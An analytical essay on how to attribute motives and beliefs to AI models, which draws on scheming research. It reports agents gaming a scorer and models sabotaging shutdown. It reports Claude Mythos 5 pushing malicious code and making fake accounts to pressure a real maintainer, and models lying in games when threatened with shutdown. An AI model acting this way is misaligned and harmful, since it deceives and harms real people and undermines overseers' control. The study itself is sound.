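In the 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe, whom researchers had taught some sign language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Some took this as a new compound word, but she may have just noticed some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, at first believed Nim was making sentences. When he and his colleagues studied video recordings, they found that Nim mostly signed after a teacher had prompted him, and often repeated the teacher's own signs.

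In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this episode with research on AI "scheming", by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's makers don't want. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. They see the same faults in much of the work on scheming, and ask for proper control conditions and more careful use of words for mental states.

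The warning applies to some of METR's evidence. An agent's reasoning may mention Hugging Face and then the scorer, and a reader may assume a purpose that connects them, as people assumed a connection between "water" and "bird". AI agents found most of the quoted remarks by searching millions of words of text for interesting ones. An agent's "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board is vivid, but it is weak evidence of why the agent later joined an attack.

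METR reported counts as well as quotations, which Washoe's admirers often failed to do. The counts would be more informative with a comparison group. If agents joined because they could not pass honestly, agents with solvable tasks should have been much less likely to join. METR reports that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which is some evidence for this explanation. But it doesn't give the rate of joining for each group, and its transcripts cover only agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that took the test.

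### Shutdown and unclear instructions

A motive that looks obvious can fail a simple test, as a case from 2025 shows. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. Many people concluded that the models wanted to survive.

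Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning was about finishing the problems. The prompt had asked it to complete them all and to allow a shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped interfering, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

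A clearer instruction would remove the reason to resist if the models were trying to obey but had misunderstood what they were told to do, but not if they wanted to go on existing. The result therefore favours misunderstanding, though it doesn't exclude a wish to survive that is weaker than the tendency to obey. Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when the prompt told them not to. How often they did so depended on how clear the instruction was and how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. So unclear instructions explain much of the original behaviour, but perhaps not all of it in every model.

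Rajamanoharan and Nanda took two motives that fitted the original conduct equally well, then changed the prompt in a way for which the two motives predicted different results. They needed no access to activations to do this.

### A real person as the target

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered an incident in its own tests in July 2026. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

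Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. It explains that the task was to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Much of what the model encountered was therefore artificial, but the maintainer was real. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI did not yet know in August how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

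If it did believe this, its conduct has an innocent explanation. It wanted the flag, it would not have wanted to hurt a real person, and it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. One can write this down in the manner of Lewis's principle of rationalization. Let G be the value that the model places on getting the flag by an attack, H how much it minds harming a real person, and p its credence that the target is real. It attacks if

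G > p × H

If G is 1 and H is 5, the model attacks when p is below 0.2 and refrains when p is higher. The attacks should stop if the model is convinced that the target is real.

AISI made nearly this change. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model into simulated replicas of the original test and asked it what the task allowed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the innocent explanation, in which the model would have behaved well if it had known one more fact.

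The inequality allows two explanations of the result. One is that Mythos 5 may not have believed what it was told, so p stayed low. Test prompts often state that their scenarios are real, and the maintainer in the replicas was simulated, so disbelief would have been correct. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This is evidence against disbelief, but it isn't conclusive, because the question may have drawn the model's attention to something it otherwise ignored, and nobody can check the answer against a known belief.

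Alternatively, H may be small. If G is 1 and H is 0.5, the model attacks even when it is certain the target is real, like a driver who agrees that speeding endangers people but speeds anyway.

A third explanation rejects the inequality because it denies that the model's view of the target affected the decision. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments. If the model was going to attack anyway and the reasoning only supplied an excuse, one would expect its arguments to be bad and new information about the target to make no difference. The model would then resemble those that answered "yes" to two opposite questions and argued for each answer. An agent that was merely indifferent to harm would not need an excuse, so the frequency of these arguments slightly favours the third explanation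 over the second. However, hacking exercises usually have simulated targets, and the model may have learned to write routinely that they are simulated.

Researchers could distinguish between the last two explanations by changing the model's reasoning as well as the prompt. They could insert a sentence in which the model concludes that the maintainer is real, then let it continue. If the model then stops attacking, the excuse was part of the reason for the attack. If it carries on, or returns to the conclusion that he is simulated, the excuse probably followed from the decision to attack.

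The lesson from the shutdown experiments may also apply here. According to Axios, AISI said the models had no instruction to avoid the internet. Telling a model that the maintainer is real gives it a fact, not a rule like the one Gemini was given, that shutdown takes priority. A model might ignore the fact and still obey a plain rule against involving anyone outside the test. We would then have to say that it cares about instructions but not much about the harm they are meant to prevent, which is a different fault from caring about neither.

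The innocent explanation is better supported in four other incidents that Anthropic has assessed. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude had therefore been given a good reason for the false belief, whereas Mythos 5 had to produce its own reason in AISI's test.

### Dishonesty and being watched

Anthropic's assessment calls Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake accounts made sense only as a way to convince the maintainer that several people wanted the code accepted, so Mythos 5 planned to deceive him, even if it took him for a character in a simulation. This attribution is safer than any claim about what it thought he was, because it follows from how the plan was supposed to work. However, whether the plan was wrong in the way that lying to someone is wrong depends on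 what the model believed about him.

AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations.

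In these explanations, the belief that a situation is a test has opposite effects. Mythos 5 supposedly attacked because it thought no real person would suffer, while the newer models supposedly held back because they thought someone was watching. Neither explanation is absurd, since each assumes a different desire. But an investigator who can choose the desire afterwards can use the same belief to explain both an attack and its absence. To avoid this, the investigator would have to vary the two thoughts separately, for example by telling a model that the people are simulated and nobody will read the transcript, or that the people are real and somebody will. A model concerned about harm should respond to whether the people are real, and one concerned about its examiners should respond to whether anybody will read the transcript.

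Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right because, given the replays, a statement in the transcript that the target is not real is poor evidence that the model would have spared a target it believed was real.

### Predictions made beforehand

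Summerfield and colleagues are right that an anecdote with a motive attached proves little. That isn't a reason to give up explaining agents by their motives, because such explanations can yield predictions that are written down before an experiment and can turn out false. If Gemini was trying to survive, it should have kept resisting after a clearer instruction. If Mythos 5 had made an innocent mistake, it should have attacked less once it was told that the maintainer was real. Both predictions failed, and people who never used words such as "wants" or "believes" would have had less reason to run either experiment.

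An interpreter can defend any attributed motive against contrary evidence by adding another attitude. For example, one could say that Gemini wanted to survive but was afraid of being caught, or that Mythos 5 cares deeply about people but firmly believes that none of them are real. Doing this repeatedly conflicts with Dennett's condition on patterns, because each addition makes the description of the motive longer. If every failed prediction requires a new addition, the description eventually becomes longer than a list of what the agent did. A single addition may still be justified if it also predicts something that nobody has yet observed.

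Researchers could use the same kind of test on the motive that METR attributed to OpenAI's agents. The table shows what agents with each of three motives would be expected to do if they received and believed information about scoring that the original agents lacked.

| What the agents learn | They want to pass | They want a genuine solution | They want to explore or break in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any correct flag passes, however they got it | Submit the flag and stop | Keep looking for a solution | Carry on |
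| The task is impossible, and reporting this counts as a pass | Report it and stop | Stop | Carry on |

If METR is right, nearly all of the agents should stop in both cases. If many carried on, the interest in the scorer that they expressed throughout their written reasoning would look more like a habit or an excuse. OpenAI has deactivated the model that carried out most of the attack, so nobody outside the company can run this experiment on it. A researcher could run it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same attack and is publicly available, but would need a properly sealed copy of the test and OpenAI's permission to switch off the cyber safeguards.

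## Whose thoughts they would be

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot playing the first role. The chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers the questions, and when the guesser gives up, it names something that fits all its answers. But if the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

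Someone who had thought of an umbrella at the start would keep naming it. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. It makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones, and every object that still fits remains possible until the chatbot names one. They call this range of possibilities, which have different probabilities, a "superposition" of objects.

If they are right, no tool could discover what the chatbot was thinking of. A system that translates activations into sentences might still output "the model is thinking of an umbrella" because an umbrella was the most likely answer at that moment. A reader could not tell from this sentence that the model had made no choice.

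### Looking for a hidden choice

Regenerating the reply is a good test because both attempts start from the same activations. If they name different objects, the activations had not determined which one the chatbot would name. But this can be a matter of degree. A chatbot that named the umbrella in 99 of 100 attempts would have come close to choosing it, even if it had not written the word down beforehand.

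*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) considers where a chatbot could keep a secret during a game. The weights are the same for every user and don't change, and the guesser can see the conversation. Chat systems often save activations to avoid repeating work, but these contain nothing the system couldn't recompute from the text. That leaves private reasoning, which helps only if the model writes the secret there and the system keeps it between turns. Many systems have discarded it after each turn, but newer Claude models keep it by default, so the argument from 2023 doesn't apply to every chatbot today.

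Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a model with nothing but the public conversation can't hold a secret. Suppose that a model is hosting Hangman, that the letters so far are "_ a _ e", and that "game" and "lake" both fit. The player guesses "g". The right reply is yes for "game" and no for "lake", but the model's reply depends only on

P(reply | conversation so far, guess)

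which is the same whichever word it supposedly chose. So it can't be right in both cases.

The proof assumes that the same conversation could have occurred with either word as the secret, so it doesn't rule out a model whose weights lead it to choose "game" whenever a conversation opens that way. Such a model could play perfectly without writing anything down, and its secret would be a disposition stored in the weights. This is not far-fetched, since Kocakir and Ugurdag mention that the models in Baldelli and colleagues' study tended to choose the same few secrets.

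Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models on Hangman and on a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fit the conversation. A model passed if it had not already given the secret away and confirmed only the one it had revealed. Without their earlier reasoning, models passed in 2% to 26% of runs. With it, they passed in 82% to 98% of Hangman runs and 16% to 82% of illness-game runs. So models can hold a hidden choice, but they seem to do it mainly by writing it down where the player can't see it. A researcher looking for the secret would do better to read that private text than to decode the activations.

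Kocakir and Ugurdag played a number game with ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and after each guess reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. In all five games ChatGPT, as host, claimed to have picked a number and then contradicted itself. The first contradiction came between turns four and seven. In one game, only 73685 fit its first six answers, but when the researchers guessed that number, it said two digits were right. At the end of four games it named a number that conflicted with most of its answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten the number.

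A more careful host could avoid these contradictions and still have no secret number. Before each answer, it would list every number that fits the game so far, pick one at random, and answer as if that were the secret. Nobody could tell from a finished game whether the host was this one or an honest one. In simulations, games against either host took 5.92 guesses on average.

Interpretationists, who judge whether a system has made a choice by its behaviour, can still distinguish the two hosts if they consider what each would have done. If we rewound the game and asked the same question again, the honest host would repeat its answer, but the improviser might not. They can therefore deny that the improviser ever chose a number.

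Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, also copied games of twenty questions, but they made the model write its chosen object in every reply. They counted a game as deceptive if the model denied every remaining candidate across the copies. None of the three models did this under the plain rules. Under a threat of shutdown for losing, Qwen-3-235B did it in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. These results measure whether a model sticks to a choice it has written down, so they don't show whether it can hold one without writing it down.

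### Weights, conversation or character

Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's whole personality is like the secret object. A language model can continue text in the voice of countless characters, and they argue that it never commits to one. In their view, it has no beliefs or goals of its own, though it can play characters that have them.

The comparison with the guessing game is weaker than it looks, because the choice of object in the game is arbitrary and nothing in the weights needs to favour an umbrella over a teapot. But a chatbot asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" however often one regenerates the reply. Shanahan and colleagues were also mainly describing models before chat training, which makes one character far more likely than the rest. The guessing game gives no reason to doubt beliefs that survive regeneration, but it does raise the question of what would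 hold them.

One candidate is the set of trained weights, which store what the model has learned and are what a company releases under a name such as Claude. But the same weights serve many conversations at once, producing the words of astronomers in some and flat-earthers in others. They also don't change during a conversation, so they could have dispositional beliefs at most, and a suspicion that arises halfway through a test must belong to something else.

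In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, and he attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything of the right kind lasts through a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) quote his argument in *What's it like to be a chat?*. One step of a conversation may run on a computer in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and only the transcript passes between them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at each appointment. Even if every doctor read a full transcript of the earlier visits, they would still be different doctors.

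Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model are far more alike than two doctors, because they have the same weights and so would continue the transcript in the same way. They could add that the computer in Virginia can calculate from the transcript every activation that the computer in Vancouver had, so the move loses nothing that staying would have kept, whereas a doctor's transcript leaves out most of what the doctor thought. They acknowledge that their reply doesn't cover products that pass a conversation between different models. According to the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Chalmers compares the conversation to an online shopping cart, which is one cart even though many machines run it.

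Keeling and Street think the character is what has the mind. They compare it to a queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, whom the players create together by acting, reacting and imagining. The user and the model create the character together in the same way, so its mind depends partly on the user's brain. Following Dennett's argument about patterns, they think the character is real because attributing beliefs and desires to it makes the conversation far easier to predict than calculating what the computers and the brain will do. If they are right, someone who inspected only the network would be looking at part of the thinker. But their account fits companions and chatbots better than it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which worked for days with no user to imagine them.

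In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) also treat the assistant as a character, but one that the network models by itself. In their account, a network learns to simulate many characters by predicting human text, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They hesitate to attribute beliefs to the network, but think that discussing the Assistant's beliefs is as sensible as discussing those of a character in a novel.

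Their best evidence is how training generalises. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests may later express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. That makes sense if the network learns what sort of character would write such a reply. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious, but someone who supplies them on request may just be helpful.

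Other researchers have changed the character directly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes steering Gemma 2 27B away from its usual character. When asked to play a judge, the model normally introduced itself as "Judge LawBot, an AI", but after steering it wrote "I am the gavel, the scale of justice". In *Many Are My Names* (2026), strengthening one feature left a Gemma model unable to give its own name and made it describe the elf it was meant to play instead of speaking as her. The network seems to use some of the same mechanisms to speak as Gemma and to speak as the elf.

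To see what depends on who we take the thinker to be, suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther who plans to sail to the edge of the world.

| Candidate | What shape does it think the Earth is? | Does it intend to sail to the edge? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Round, if weights have beliefs | No, since they also produce characters with other plans |
| The conversation | Round, if it would drop the act when the answer mattered | No, though it may intend to keep up the act |
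| The character | Flat | Yes, in the story |

The suspicion that Anthropic found in the blackmail test raises the same problem, because an author can know that a scene is invented when the character in it doesn't. "Claude believed, but did not say" could describe either of two cases. If Claude's network represents the engineer as fictional but uses this only to write a convincing scene, the Assistant doesn't suspect or hide anything. If the representation affects what the Assistant decides to do, it is more natural to say that the Assistant suspects a test.

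Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything the network does. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it might have no more aims than the laws of physics do. In one experiment they describe, a user announces a coin toss. Heads means the model gets a probability puzzle, and tails means it has to help poison a city's water. The text stops just before the result, so the network has to continue the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same network before chat training mostly gave both outcomes about equal chances.

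The Assistant's preferences evidently affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Training may have made the network less likely to produce text that leads towards tasks the Assistant prefers to avoid, whichever character is speaking, so we don't need a second agent to explain this effect. But it means that a preference found in the activations can't automatically be attributed to the Assistant character.

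To have beliefs and desires, the thinker, whatever it is, needs stable dispositions to act as well as representations. For Goldstein and Levinstein, this means that a model's words would have to be stable enough that goals best explain them. In 2024 they found the behaviour of models in games suggestive but judged the evidence inconclusive. The agents of 2026 provide better evidence, since hundreds of them pursued information about the scorer for days and by several routes. But this stability was within particular runs with a particular task. If a tendency lasted through one run and disappeared in the next, that would be a reason to attribute the goal to the conversation rather than to the weights.

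### Borrowed meaning

A shopping list with "milk" on it is about milk only because people use the word that way. The shopper's thought about milk doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it. Searle called the list's kind of aboutness derived intentionality and the thought's kind original, or intrinsic, intentionality. He held that a computer program can have only derived intentionality. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rulebook to match symbols and hand back good answers. Searle argued that the man understands neither the questions nor the answers, and that a computer running the same rules as a program would understand no more than he does.

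The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still understand no Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it sounds because, as with a chatbot, it is hard to say who the thinker is. The man may play the role of the weights or the hardware, and his failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle what a character he produces understands. Dennett attacked the distinction itself, arguing that human thoughts get their content from natural selection much as an artefact's states get theirs from its makers and users.

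Searle's distinction also applies more easily to a model's words than to its activations. English speakers have conventions for "milk", but no one has any for the activations that track a disc in Othello-GPT. The network used those activations before any researcher interpreted them, so if they are about the board, they didn't get their meaning from a reader.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, concentrate on the words. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models don't have those intentions. In their main example, Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the cricket bat, but what she said still seems false. Her intention determined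 which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners would naturally have understood her differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point beyond ambiguous words, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker's intentions help to determine which conventions apply. (They accept that people can still learn true things from a chatbot's output.)

A common reply is that models inherit meanings from the people whose language they use. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell them apart. Perhaps a model that has never seen a tree can do the same. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether models belong to our speech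 community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that deferring to others doesn't usually settle whether a speaker means the animal or the sports equipment by "bat", since the community uses the word for both. Deferring to someone also seems to involve intending to use the word as they do, and whether models have intentions is the question at issue.

Activations might help determine which meaning "bat" has when a network writes it. If the network's features for flying mammals were active when it wrote the word, and replacing them with features for sports equipment changed what it wrote next, something inside it would distinguish the two meanings as Sita's intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this is a representation and not an intention, but they would then need to explain why choosing between the meanings takes an intention when a representation can apparently do it.

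Cappelen and Dever argue in the opposite direction, from the fact that chatbots answer questions to the conclusion that they have beliefs and intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with them that meaningful speech requires intentions, but the two pairs disagree about whether it is more obvious that the answers mean something or that chatbots lack intentions. The guessing game gives us a reason not to trust the impression of meaning too much, because it is just as natural to say that the chatbot has thought of an object, and that can be false.

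### A name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that models are like photocopiers. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him even if someone made the copy by accident, because its words come from words a person wrote. A machine that replaced the names in sentences could produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new. The sentence is still meaningful because the machine takes each word from human writing and keeps the structure that made the original intelligible. Language models do something similar on a much larger scale, so the meaning of even their new text might come entirely from human writing.

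Lederman and Mahowald then describe a case that this account doesn't cover. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. It can't have inherited that reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for him.

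They consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the missing reference:

- *People who rated the model's answers.* Models without such training seem able to invent names too.
- *The developers.* Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful names.
- *The user.* The same prompt could come from a random process with no user behind it.
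- *The reader.* If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rainy days, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

None of these replies works in every case, but Lederman and Mahowald find the last most promising. If the model itself has beliefs and intentions, the problem disappears, because it can name Robespierre as anyone else could. They think interpretationists already have some reason to accept that it does, since explaining a model's behaviour by beliefs and intentions is much easier than explaining it by next-word prediction, and often nearly as accurate.

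It is less clear that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre at all. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the same scaffold on the same day. We can't tell from GPT-4's words which of them it meant. One could ask it who Marion Starlight was and regenerate the answer many times. If it always named Robespierre, that would be some evidence that the name had a settled reference. If it sometimes named Saint-Just, the name would be like the object in twenty questions. It would be better evidence still if features for Robespierre were active while the model invented the name and affected which facts it gave.

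### Trained to predict the next word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also base their second premise on how models are trained. This is a version of the most popular argument against attributing thoughts to models, which is that they only predict the next word. Shanahan and colleagues similarly describe a language model's function as working out which words are likely to come next.

Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy applies here, because how a system was trained doesn't settle what it learned to do in order to succeed. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but someone doing a crossword isn't trying to leave descendants. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that there is no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but they ask whether it comes to represent the world as a means of predicting text. The Othello-GPT results suggest that it can. By the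 same reasoning, training a model to be honest doesn't show that it intends to be honest, since it may have learned something else that earned the same rewards.

Training isn't irrelevant, however. It can't tell us what a network computes, but it may help to determine what the network's states are about.

### Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water there is not H₂O but a different chemical, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet." Their brains are in the same state, apart from the XYZ in the double's body, which doesn't matter to the argument. Yet the man on Earth is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. Putnam concluded that what is in a speaker's head doesn't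 determine what his words refer to. Tyler Burge and others later argued the same about the contents of thoughts.

Now suppose a company on each planet trains a language model. The training texts are the same letter for letter, and so are the random starting numbers, so every weight and activation is the same. If Putnam is right, the model on Earth writes about H₂O and the other writes about XYZ, provided they write about anything. No probe, intervention or translation into English could reveal this difference, because the networks are identical.

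Many philosophers think that the two speakers also share something, sometimes called narrow content. For example, both think the stuff is drinkable and look for it when thirsty. Interpretability researchers can investigate this shared content, which is often what matters for predicting behaviour. They can also look outside the network, at the training data and the system's surroundings, which Chalmers included among the facts for interpreting a machine.

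Cases like this can also arise on Earth. Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real software maintainer, and the UK AI Security Institute later put the model into replicas of that situation with a simulated maintainer. If the text had been the same in both, the activations would have been too. A state that represented the maintainer as simulated would have been mistaken in the first case and correct in the second, and it would have been about a living person only in the first. To tell which case it was, a researcher would have to find out who was receiving the messages.
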